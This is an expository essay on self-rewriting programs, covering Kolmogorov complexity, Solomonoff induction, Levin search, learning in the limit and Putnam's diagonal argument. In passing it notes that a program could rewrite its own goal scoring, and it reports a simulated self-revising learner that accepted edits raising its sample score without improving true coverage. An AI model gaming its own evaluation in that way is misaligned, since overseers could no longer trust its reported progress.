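# Self-rewriting programs in algorithmic information theory and inductive inference

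## Programs, universal priors and self-rewriting

A self-rewriting program changes its own instructions while it runs. It may change a single number or replace its whole text, including the part that decides on later changes. Two branches of theoretical computer science give exact ways to study such programs. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theory of inductive inference studies how a learner can infer the rule behind a finite set of data. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded algorithmic information theory in the 1960s. Solomonoff came to it through inductive inference, while looking for a general method of prediction.

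A program that rewrites itself can become faster, search in better places, keep what it has worked out, or change its goal, but some limits remain however long it continues. The central question about self-rewriting is which limits it can remove and which it can't, and most of the tools for answering it are decades old.

### Universal machines and program length

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given that program as input. If we number all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φᵢ(x) for the output of program i on input x, then a universal machine takes the pair (i, x) and returns φᵢ(x). An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be a universal machine.

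A machine that can run every program must run some that never halt. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose there were a computable list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of exactly those functions whose programs halt on every input. The function g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would then also halt on every input, but it differs from each fᵢ at input i, so it is not on the list. If the list also includes programs that run forever, the contradiction disappears, because fₓ(x) may have no value. No general test can identify such programs in advance, and they cause nearly every difficulty discussed below.

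The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine U, the reference machine, output x. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a large K, since few strings can be compressed much. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can be output by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

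The definition depends on U, and Zvonkin and Levin write in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* that complexity "depends essentially on the method of decoding". Kolmogorov limited this dependence with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most c. The proof uses an interpreter, written in U's language, that runs V's programs. Putting it in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same construction works in the other direction.

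How reassuring the invariance theorem is depends on whether the machines or the string is chosen first. If we fix the two machines and then let the string grow, the constant becomes negligible relative to the string's length, so the complexities per symbol converge. If the string is chosen first, as Sterkenburg points out, the difference can be any size, because someone can always build a universal machine on which that string has a one-bit program.

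No program computes K(x). If one did, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with K(x) greater than a million. This second program would consist of the program for K, a loop, and the number one million, which takes a few dozen bits to write down. If the program for K is long, a larger number can replace the million. The second program would then be shorter than the K value of the string it prints, which is a contradiction. K(x) can still be approximated from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that produces x. The recorded length is never below K(x), but no general method can tell when it has stopped falling.

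### The universal prior

Prediction needs a probability for each string before any data arrive. Solomonoff's proposal, as given in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, uses a universal machine with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape and a work tape. The input tape holds random bits, as if from tosses of a fair coin. The universal prior P(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x.

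To turn this into a formula, call an input a minimal code for x if it makes the machine print something beginning with x, and stops doing so when one removes its last bit. A particular input of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L). Hence

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|s|), summed over all minimal codes s for x,

where |s| is the length of s. Take a toy case in which x has just three minimal codes, of 3, 5 and 5 bits. Then P(x) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 0.1875. The shortest code alone contributes 0.125, two thirds of the total, which is why 2^(−K(x)) serves as a rough stand-in for P(x). Strings with short descriptions get high probability, and a string with many descriptions gets some extra.

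Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning this prior on the data seen so far. After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is P(x1) / (P(x0) + P(x1)). The denominator is usually smaller than P(x), because some programs print x and then compute forever without printing more. Dividing by the sum instead of P(x) makes the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1.

The same predictor can also be seen as a weighted average of the predictions of every method that a program can describe. Each method's weight is its prior probability, which is higher for shorter descriptions, times the probability it gave to the data so far. Methods that predict badly gradually lose influence, but any method that still fits the data keeps a nonzero weight.

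How good are the predictions? Suppose a source μ produces bits according to some probabilistic rule, and let k be the number of bits needed to describe μ to the reference machine. At every step μ has a true probability for the next bit, and Solomonoff induction has an estimate. Square the difference, add over all steps, and take the expected value over the sequences μ might produce. The convergence theorem, which Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates from work he published in 1978, puts this total at no more than

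(k ln 2) / 2.

For k = 100, the bound is 100 × 0.6931 / 2, or about 34.7, whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a trillion. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500 for a sequence of any length.

The proof rests on an inequality that *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* credits to Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's. Since μ has a k-bit description, it is one of the methods in the average, with weight about 2^(−k). The prior therefore dominates the source, meaning that P(x) ≥ 2^(−k) μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms shows that ln(μ(x)/P(x)) is at most k ln 2. The expected value of that logarithm is a sum with one term per step. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and is at least twice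 the squared difference. The expected total of the squared differences is therefore at most (k ln 2)/2, which is the theorem's bound.

The number k depends on the reference machine, so Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) add a constant to the bound in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. Ten extra bits of description raise the bound by about 3.5. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) repeats the warning that a bad enough machine can make the bound arbitrarily large. Solomonoff saw this dependence as an opportunity, because a researcher can build prior knowledge into the machine and a learner can keep changing the machine as it learns.

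The theorem also requires the whole source to have a short description. Bauwens and Kuznetsov studied sequences where only part of the data follows a simple rule: every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits may be anything. The errors on the even bits tend to zero, but on some sequences they add up to infinity. The squared errors still have a finite sum, though the bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove for general patterns grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. The practical effect is limited, because the sequences with an infinite sum of errors are incomputable and every computable source has probability zero of producing one.

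### Approximating what no program can compute

P(x) is incomputable for the same reason as K(x). Summing over all minimal codes for x would require knowing whether each input that has not yet produced x ever will.

P(x) is easy to approximate from below. To get the estimate at stage s, one runs the first s inputs for s steps each and adds up 2^(−L) for every minimal code found, where L is the code's length. The estimate never decreases, and it converges to P(x). In the toy case, the two 5-bit codes might finish quickly, leaving the estimate at 0.0625 for a very long time, until the 3-bit code prints x and the estimate triples. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff compares this with the square root of 2, which fractions can approximate as closely as desired but never equal. He concedes that the comparison is limited, because one can tell how large the remaining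 error is for the square root but can never put a useful bound on it for the universal prior.

No computable predictor does as well as Solomonoff induction on every computable sequence. A short construction, which Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Carnap's inductive logic, proves this. Given any computable predictor, the construction builds an infinite sequence in which each bit is 1 if the predictor gave 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor is off by at least 0.5 at every step, so its total squared error is at least 250,000 after a million bits. But the sequence is computable by a program only slightly longer than the predictor, so Solomonoff induction has a small finite total error on it.

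Solomonoff concluded that incomputability is an acceptable drawback, since no predictor that catches every describable regularity can avoid it. Sterkenburg thinks it is a more serious problem than it looks. P(x) can be approximated from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and successive approximations of the ratio may rise or fall. Predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a computable sequence of guesses converges to them, with no computable bound on when the guesses stop changing. Anyone who needs a prediction by a given time must therefore stop the sequence at some point. If a computable rule decides where, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

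Solomonoff answered that practical work doesn't require knowing how far an approximation is from the ideal, only how well it predicts, which can be measured on held-out data. This is a fair defence of using approximations, but it does not restore the guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) quantifies the loss. If an approximation lies within divergence η of the universal prior, its worst-case error on a source of complexity K can still grow like η · 2^K. At K = 100, 2^K is about 10^30, so an approximation can predict very well on average and still fail badly on particular sources of modest complexity.

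### Levin search

The universal prior ranks programs by length and ignores their running time, which a search must take into account. Levin's 1973 paper on universal search was two pages long and, according to *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*, stated its theorem on optimal search without a proof.

The idea is easiest to see with two algorithms, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents it. If nobody knows which of A and B will solve a problem faster, run both at half speed. The answer arrives after at most twice the time of the faster one. Levin search does this with all programs at once, and since there are infinitely many it shares out the time unequally, giving each program a share proportional to its prior probability p. For a program of L bits, p is typically 2^(−L). In the version with restarts:

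1. Set a time limit T.
2. Run each program for at most pT steps, counting the time it takes to check its answer.
3. If an answer passes the check, stop.
4. Otherwise double T and begin again.

Each round takes at most T steps, because the probabilities add up to no more than 1. A program with probability p gets pT of those steps, so one that needs t steps succeeds once T exceeds t/p. Doubling T may overshoot this by a factor of 2, and the abandoned rounds may take as many steps again, so the search takes at most 4t/p steps. Solomonoff gives 2t/p for this version and t/p for one that runs all programs in parallel, which needs far more memory. Programs that never halt don't stall the search, since each is stopped when it has used its share of the steps.

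Suppose the solution is a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps. Then t/p is 1,000 × 2^20, or about a billion steps, which take about one second on a machine that executes a billion steps per second. A 40-bit solution with the same running time would take nearly 13 days on that machine.

Levin search only works on problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Factoring a large number qualifies, because one multiplication tests the answer, but writing a good novel does not. If the best program for a class of problems takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n, Levin search takes on the order of f(n)/p steps, where p is the probability the search assigns to that program. As Schmidhuber notes in *The New AI*, the factor 1/p does not depend on n, but it can be enormous. He remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe, so many asymptotically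 optimal methods are useless in practice. The practical value of Levin search therefore depends on what the same paper calls the bias, the probability distribution over programs that guides a search before the next task arrives.

Levin complexity, Kt(x), is the minimum of program length plus the logarithm of running time, over all programs that output x. According to *The program is still there* (2026), Levin search finishes within a constant factor of 2^Kt(x) steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a short program that runs for too long cannot attain the minimum.

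### Programs that use their own text

A program that edits itself needs access to its own text. On a real computer it can read its own file, but even without one, Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees this access in every general programming language. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this form of the theorem: for every computable function f that turns program texts into program texts and always halts, there is a program e that behaves exactly like the program f(e). Informally, a programmer may write "let s be the text of this program" as a line of code, and some program carries it out.

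At first sight this looks impossible, since a program that quotes itself in full would have to be longer than itself. The way out is to store a template and use it twice, once as a quotation and once as an instruction. In Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

The expression `s % s` inserts the template into itself, rebuilding the whole line character for character. The program then measures the result and prints 51, its own length, without opening any file. Replacing `len` with any other computable operation on text makes the program perform that operation on itself.

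Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to build a program that simulates its own code for a bounded number of steps, scores the outcome, and outputs an edited version of itself, which can then do the same. The simulation is bounded because the theorem requires f to halt on every input, and an unbounded simulation might not halt. The construction proves that such programs exist, but the quality of their edits depends entirely on the scoring and editing rules that someone supplies.

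### Rewriting as a change of data

Self-modification now has an exact definition. At step t let p_t be the program text and m_t the rest of the memory, and let i_t be whatever input arrives. The machine follows one fixed, computable rule δ:

(p_{t+1}, m_{t+1}, o_t) = δ(p_t, m_t, i_t),

with o_t the output. An ordinary program keeps p_t constant. Self-modification is any step at which p_{t+1} differs from p_t. A prior, a search procedure, a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) and a utility function can all be stretches of the text p_t, so the definition covers changes to each of them.

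Next, we build a program q whose text never changes. Its memory initially holds the pair (p_0, m_0). In a loop, q reads the input, applies δ to the stored pair, prints the output and stores the new pair. By induction, its memory holds (p_t, m_t) after t rounds, so q and the self-rewriting program print the same output, and if one halts, so does the other. We can write q as an ordinary program because δ is computable, since the original machine already carries it out.

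For example, suppose line 1 of a program reads "print 1", line 2 doubles the number in line 1, and line 3 jumps back to line 1. The program prints 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and after three passes line 1 reads "print 8". The fixed program "set n to 1; print n; double n; repeat" has the same output, but it keeps the changing number in the variable n instead of in its code.

Self-rewriting therefore adds nothing to the class of computable functions, and no sequence of rewrites ends in a program that computes K(x) or the universal prior. A self-rewriting program can produce guesses that converge on K(x), but so can a fixed program. Also, q is longer than p_0 only by the constant length of the interpreter, which limits what a program without input can gain.

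Computer scientists have reached the same result from more practical directions. Malware authors rewrite code at run time to hide it from scanners, and *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* gives a procedure that turns any such program into one that doesn't modify itself. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) uses pushdown systems, which are simple abstract programs with a stack, and adds instructions that replace one rule with another. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) converts these into equivalent ordinary pushdown systems by making the current set of rules part of the state. The new system needs a state for each rule set that could arise, and the number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of rules.

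The argument holds only if the unmodified programs are powerful enough to run an interpreter and the rule δ stays fixed and computable. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied Ianov schemata, a model far weaker than a universal machine. Some self-modifying schemata have ordinary equivalents, but certain programs that grow as they run have none, so rewriting adds power in that model. A program that downloads new code still meets the second condition, because the download is input that q also receives. A program that acquired hardware capable of deciding the halting problem would violate it, but the new power would come from the hardware.

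In an exchange on the SL4 mailing list about self-improving programs, Denis (2008) concluded that a program's rewriting of itself is "only an illusion", because code and data do not differ in substance. Matt Mahoney accepted the point about code and data and asked what self-improvement could then mean. But Denis's conclusion applies only to which functions are computable, and two programs that compute the same function can still differ in nearly everything their users care about.

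The clearest benefit of self-rewriting is speed. *k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs* (Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig, 1992) compares idealised computers whose programs can change with ones whose programs cannot, and proves that the modifiable programs are more efficient on a simple task of moving data. Gains from a better algorithm are much larger. A program that sorts a million items by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. If it overwrites that routine with a good sorting method, it needs only about 20 million.

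Bias can also change, and the formula t/p measures the effect on search time. If a rewrite raises the prior probability of the 40-bit solution above from 2^(−40) to 2^(−20), the search shrinks from 13 days to one second. The probabilities must still sum to at most 1, so raising the probability of some programs means lowering that of others. A new bias speeds up the search on tasks that resemble the ones it came from and slows it on other tasks.

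A program's stored knowledge grows whenever it saves a result instead of recomputing it. A table of solved problems doesn't let the program compute anything it couldn't already compute given enough time, but it replaces a search that takes days with a lookup. Mahoney wanted to reserve the term "self-improvement" for systems that use no outside information beyond what they had at the start, which excludes most of what people ordinarily call learning.

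A self-rewriting program can also change its goals. A chess program may contain a line that scores a win as 1 and a draw as 0. If it overwrites that line so that a draw scores 1 and a win 0, it remains within the same class of computable functions but plays quite differently from the next move on. The simulation argument doesn't determine which scoring the program will keep. It does imply that a ban on editing code would not by itself keep the goals fixed, because a program whose text never changes can store its scoring rule in memory and change it there.

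## Learners that change their own method of inference

A learner may start with one way of drawing conclusions from data and replace it when another does better. For example, a program that forecasts sales from last month's average might switch to a seasonal model after a bad December. By the simulation argument above, some fixed program makes exactly the same forecasts, both before and after the switch. This equivalence doesn't establish how much either kind of learner can learn, which requires a definition of success that allows a learner to revise its conclusions.

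### Learning in the limit

E. Mark Gold gave the standard definition of identification in the limit in 1967. A learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of an unknown function one at a time, and after each value it names a program as its current hypothesis. It identifies f in the limit if it changes its hypothesis only finitely often and the final one is a program for f. A learner learns a class of functions if it identifies every function in the class in this way. Gold's paper was about languages. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the large literature on the version for functions.

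One way to meet the definition is to learn by enumeration. The learner has a computable list of functions that halt on every input, and its hypothesis is always the first function on the list that agrees with all the data. Suppose the list begins n, 2n, n², and the data for n = 0, 1, 2 are 0, 1, 4. After the first two values, the hypothesis is n. The third value rules out n, and 2n is already ruled out because it gives 2 at n = 1, so the learner moves to n². If the unknown function is n², the learner never changes its hypothesis again. But the data seen so far can't show that the hypothesis is final, because a later function on the list might agree with n² up to n = 1,000 and then differ.

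Janis Barzdin's version, next-value prediction, drops the hypotheses and evaluates only the predictions. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) states it for binary sequences. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far, always halts, and returns a guess for the next bit. It learns to predict a sequence if every guess is right from some point on, though again nobody needs to know when that point has come.

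For predictors of this kind, enumeration is as powerful as any other method. Given any predictor, we can extend each finite string forever with the predictor's guesses, which gives a computable list of sequences. Every sequence the predictor learns is on this list, because its guesses for that sequence are all correct from some point on. A learner that works through the list can therefore learn everything the original predictor learns. No computable list contains every computable sequence, so no predictor of this kind learns them all.

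### Putnam's argument

Putnam's construction from the previous section leads to the same conclusion more directly. Its target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took the aim of Carnap's programme to be a universal learning machine, which would have to be computable and converge on every computable pattern. Putnam proved that no method of Carnap's kind can do both. The modern form of the construction works against any computable method. It starts with the empty string, repeatedly runs the method on the bits so far, and adds the opposite of the bit the method guesses.

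For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the construction starts the sequence with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. Continuing this way produces 101010…, a very simple pattern in which the predictor gets every bit wrong.

This looks easy to repair. Give the learner another method, which guesses the opposite of the last bit (and 0 at the start), and let it follow whichever method has made fewer mistakes, with the majority rule preferred when they are level. On 101010… the repaired learner makes two mistakes, switches to the alternating method, and is right from then on. But the repaired learner is still one computable method, so we can apply Putnam's construction to it. The result is

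100 111 000 111 000 …,

with the blocks of three continuing forever. The learner switches back and forth between its two methods and is wrong about every bit.

A method that recognises blocks of three would handle this sequence, but a learner that included it would have a different bad sequence. The same is true of a learner that invents and tests new methods and rewrites its rule for choosing among them. If a program does all this and always produces a guess, the whole process is one computable method, and the construction can find each bit by running that process from the beginning. If a rewrite sends the learner into an endless loop, it avoids the construction only because it stops making predictions.

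Putnam believed that the hypothetico-deductive method escapes his diagonal argument against Carnap's inductive methods. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed and predicts with the earliest one that fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually accepts it and never gives it up. Sterkenburg, drawing on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that whether the method escapes depends on where the proposals come from. If a program generates them, then that program and the selection rule together form a computable method, and the diagonal argument applies to it. If they come from outside, the method depends on input, and no program could supply a stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis and nothing else. Carnap's methods would do just as well with the same input, but Putnam's comparison gives it only to the hypothetico-deductive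 method.

I think this reply succeeds, so a learner can converge on every computable pattern only by receiving something that no program can produce. Nobody knows how to test whether human scientists receive such a thing from their intuition.

A learner that receives proposals from outside must also decide how to use them. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares a learner that averages over all its hypotheses with one that adopts the most probable hypothesis and switches when another overtakes it. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the expected total error is at most ln(1/w) for averaging and at most 21/w for switching. Error here is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. For w = 2^(−20), the bound is about 14 for averaging and about 22 million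 for switching. Switching often does far better than its bound, but in some artificial cases its error is of that order.

### An incomputable ideal

Solomonoff induction avoids Putnam's argument only because it is incomputable, but its defenders can point to a weaker property: the universal prior is the largest, up to a constant factor, of all the priors that a program can approximate from below. The class of computable priors has no such largest member.

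In the 2026 chapter on Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg generalises Putnam's argument to show that Solomonoff's predictions cannot even be approximated from below. Suppose a program could approximate from below the probability that the next bit is 1. If we feed the predictor only ones, it must eventually give 1 a probability above one half, because 111… is a computable sequence, and the approximation will eventually rise above one half too. When it does, we insert a 0, then return to ones until the same thing happens again, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each inserted 0 a probability below one half. It therefore never converges on this sequence, which contradicts the fact that Solomonoff induction converges on all computable sequences, so no such program exists.

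Putnam's original construction still works if we count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method in order to include Solomonoff induction. The construction then needs an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that tells whether any given program halts. For each limit-computable predictor, it yields a limit-computable sequence on which the predictor always fails. Sterkenburg adds that the same thing happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability.

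Defenders mainly reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Approximations come closer to the ideal as they run for more steps, so progress in machine learning might be a gradual approach to Solomonoff induction as computers become faster.

Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives any guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation of it under some choice of reference machine and step limit, and the theory gives no basis for preferring one machine. This leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to study the inevitable bias of their method.

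The complaint about reference machines is weaker if one fixes the machine before looking at any methods. Raising the step limit then adds programs in a definite order, so one approximation can be closer to the ideal than another. However, no approximation regains the ideal's guarantee, even if a learner keeps rewriting itself into better approximations.

### How long a general predictor must be

No predictor can learn every computable sequence, and Legg proved that a short predictor can't even learn all the reasonably simple ones. Let Cₙ be the set of sequences that programs of at most n bits generate. Any predictor that learns all of Cₙ has a complexity of at least n, up to a constant that doesn't depend on n.

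The proof uses Putnam's construction, which turns a predictor p into a sequence that p cannot learn. A program for this sequence consists of p and a fixed loop of c bits, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p learns everything in Cₙ, then this sequence lies outside Cₙ, so its complexity is more than n. Hence K(p) is more than n − c.

A predictor of n + O(log n) bits is enough to eventually predict any infinite sequence generated by a program of at most n bits. It contains the number h of programs with at most n bits that produce output forever. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 bits. It then finds one whose first k bits match the data and guesses its next bit. Early on, some of these h programs may later stop producing output. Once k is large enough, only the programs that run forever get that far,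 and the data have ruled out every one that generates a different sequence, so the predictor is always right from then on. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits, including those that mark where the number ends.

No program can compute h for all n, because h contains the answers to many halting problems. The lower bound applies to a self-rewriting learner as a whole, and the learner's complexity is at most that of its initial text plus a constant. On any reasonable reference machine, a learner that starts with 10,000 bits therefore cannot rewrite itself into one that learns every sequence of complexity up to 20,000 bits. It might do so if a teacher gave it the missing bits, but the sequence it is trying to predict does not contain them.

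Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by zeros. But Legg also proved that for every n there is a single sequence, of complexity about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The proof uses a learner that adopts better methods by always following whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which this learner makes infinitely many mistakes. Each of these is also a mistake by the predictor it is following, and there are only finitely many predictors, so every one of them ends up making infinitely many mistakes.

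Sequences that require long predictors are probably not much of a worry in themselves for people who build learners, because they are also extremely slow to compute. If some program produces the first n bits of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n, then one fixed, short predictor learns that sequence. This predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that fits the bits seen so far. It is useless in practice, since by the 50th bit it needs about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. Rewriting is useful because time is limited; with unlimited time, a learner could do without it and still learn every sequence that we could plausibly compute.

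Legg's last theorem shows that for any consistent formal system that can express the claim "p learns all of Cₙ", there is a number m such that the system cannot prove the claim for any n above m. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, stop at the first proof of such a claim for Cₙ, and output the predictor p. This program needs only about log n bits, but p must have a complexity of about n. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable systems and concludes that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental. A learner that adopts a new method only after proving that it learns all of Cₙ would face the same limit.

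### Learners that cannot be merged

An obvious way to improve on two learners that are good at different problems is to combine them. For next-value predictors, this always works if the combination follows whichever predictor has made fewer mistakes so far. If predictor A makes only c mistakes in total on some sequence, the combination stops following predictor B once B has made more than c, so it makes at most 2c + 1 mistakes.

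For learners in Gold's sense the combination may be impossible. Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum proved this in 1975, in what is now called the non-union theorem. Their example uses two classes of functions:

- The functions that are zero at all but finitely many inputs. A learner can assume that every value it hasn't seen yet is 0, and it changes its mind only when it meets another nonzero value.
- The self-describing functions. The first value f(0) of such a function is the number of a program that computes f. A learner reads this value, names that program, and never changes its mind.

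No learner identifies both classes. Suppose some learner M did. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program e that outputs its own number at 0 and computes its later values by simulating M. Once e has fixed a finite list of values σ, the list can be continued with zeros forever, or with a single 1 followed by zeros forever. Both continuations give functions that are zero almost everywhere, so M must eventually settle on a correct program for each. Because the two functions differ, M must abandon the hypothesis it holds after σ on at least one of them. The program e searches for a continuation that makes M do this, adopts its values up to the point where M changes its hypothesis, and repeats the process. The resulting function is self-describing, but M changes its hypothesis about it infinitely often and so fails to identify it.

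A naive combined learner could trust f(0) until the program with that number gives a wrong value. This can fail if the true function is zero almost everywhere, because f(0) may happen to be the number of a program that never halts. Such a program never gives a wrong value, so the learner would never discover its mistake, whereas it would always discover a wrong prediction. If the learner instead distrusts f(0) whenever the program is slow, it may keep abandoning a correct program that takes a long time.

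Self-describing functions also help separate definitions of learning. A learner needs only one guess for each of them, but no enumeration contains them all. Given any list h₀, h₁, h₂, … of functions that halt everywhere, a program can output its own number at 0 and hₙ(n + 1) + 1 at each n + 1. This program computes a self-describing function that differs from every function on the list. By contrast, the functions that are zero almost everywhere are easy to enumerate, but a learner with a single guess can always be wrong about them, because the next value may be a 1.

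Behaviourally correct learning is a variation in which the learner may keep changing its program forever, provided that from some point on every version computes f. For example, it can learn the class of functions for which all but finitely many values are numbers of programs for the function itself. The learner repeats the latest value as its hypothesis, and from some point on it is always right, though it may never settle on one program. No learner in Gold's sense identifies this class. *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, a collection of computer-checked proofs, confirms that behaviourally correct learning is strictly more powerful than Gold's version but still cannot learn all computable functions, and that the non-union theorem holds for both.

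A sceptic may call self-describing functions a trick, since the first value of each one gives the learner a correct program number. Barzdin suggested counting a class as learnable only if it remains learnable after every suitable computable transformation. The self-describing functions fail this test because the learner depends on the first value. If we delete that value from each function, we get every computable function that halts on all inputs, because the recursion theorem lets us put a correct program number in front of any of them. That class is unlearnable by the non-union theorem.

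### When can the teacher leave?

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, applies the same distinctions to agents that revise their own solver, their own tests, and the procedure that makes the revisions. Such an agent can consult a source of answers, A, such as a database. The simulation argument still holds. If the agent answers every question after finitely many revisions, an ordinary program with access to A could give the same answers. Adding a teacher raises the limit from what is computable from A to what is computable from A and the teacher together. A finite set of training data does not raise the limit, because a program can include the data in its text.

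Limiting revision can go further, because the agent never announces a final answer and its answers need only be limit-computable. For example, when asked whether a given program halts, the agent guesses "no", runs the program, and changes its guess to "yes" if the program stops. It changes each guess at most once and is right in the limit about every program, although no program decides the halting problem. By a classical theorem, limiting revision over A yields exactly what a program could compute with an oracle for the halting problem of machines that use A.

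This extra power disappears if someone needs to know that the guess is final. If a program could always compute a stage at which the guess is correct, it could output the guess from that stage, so the question would already be computable from A. Lu proves that no general procedure can certify that the guesses have stopped changing, even for agents that change each guess at most once. Adding layers of self-revision doesn't help, because a finite number of layers that each halt is still a finite computation.

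In special cases a learner can know that it has finished. In Lu's example, a teacher has a secret rule that looks only at the three lowest binary digits of a number. The rule selects some of these digits, adds them up, and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. There are eight possible rules. Suppose that the true one adds the ones digit and the twos digit, and that the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6:

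| Number | Ones, twos, fours digits | True rule (ones + twos) | Rival rule (fours only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

After three different questions, the learner still can't tell the true rule from its rival. The question about 6 added no information, because the digits of 6 are the sums of the digits of 3 and 5, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. The answer for 6 must be the sum of the earlier answers, 0 + 1 = 1, whatever the rule is. If the learner asks about 1 instead, the answer is 1, so the rule includes the ones digit. The answer 0 for 3 then means the rule also includes the twos digit, and the answer 1 for 5 means it leaves out the fours digit. Only one rule fits all three answers, so the learner can answer for every number without the teacher.

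Lu's protocol lets the learner rewrite the part that proposes questions any number of times. A fixed check rejects any question whose answer already follows from earlier answers and replaces it with one from a prepared list, here 1, 2 and 4. With r independent digits, r questions are always enough. No learner can guarantee success with fewer, because there are 2^r rules and each answer gives only one bit.

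All this requires knowing beforehand that only three digits matter. In general, the learner cannot work out such facts by examining the code that extracts the features. Consider a feature that is 1 at n if a certain program halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The learner needs one question if the program halts and none if it never halts, since the feature is then always 0. A procedure that could always tell how many questions are enough would therefore solve the halting problem.

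Without such knowledge, a learner has to rely on tests. Lu ran simulations with rules over 8, 12 and 16 digits, in which most questions came from a restricted set of inputs. When a tenth of the questions came from the full range, a learner that consulted its teacher only until its predictions stopped changing exceeded the 2% error target in 193 of 600 trials. A learner that asked the questions on the prepared list was exactly right in all 600 trials and used fewer than half as many of the teacher's answers.

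Another simulation tested whether revising the order of the questions helps. Lu measured the share of inputs whose answers the learner could already determine with certainty, averaged over the period before it finished. After the common inputs changed, this share was 9% for a learner with a frozen order and 50% for one that kept revising its order. A fixed method that chose the most informative next question from the current sample reached 53%, in about a ninth of the time. Before the change, the self-revising learner had accepted edits that raised its score on the sample but left its true coverage unchanged.

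## Solomonoff's learner that rewrites its own prior

Ray Solomonoff worked for most of his career on a learner that revises its prior, the probability it gives to each program before the next problem arrives. After solving a problem, the learner raises the probability of programs like the solution, so later searches reach similar programs sooner.

Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, described the first version of this learner during the Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence. A much shorter version of the paper appeared in 1957. The machine learns from small grids of symbols. In some grids, an equals sign stands before a row of binary digits, and the row below repeats them. In others, a tilde replaces the equals sign, and the row below swaps every 0 and 1. The machine has to fill in a missing digit. It looks for patterns that have never failed, such as "after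 an equals sign, a 1 has another 1 beneath it", and builds new patterns by combining parts of old ones. Each part has a utility, and in the corrected version a new pattern's initial utility is the product of its parts' utilities.

Solomonoff worked through twenty problems on paper, and the machine did not always learn what he intended. In one tilde problem, he wanted it to connect the tilde with swapping digits, but it found the right answer from the neighbouring column and ignored the tilde. The machine would learn the connection only from a problem that it could not solve using the neighbouring column alone.

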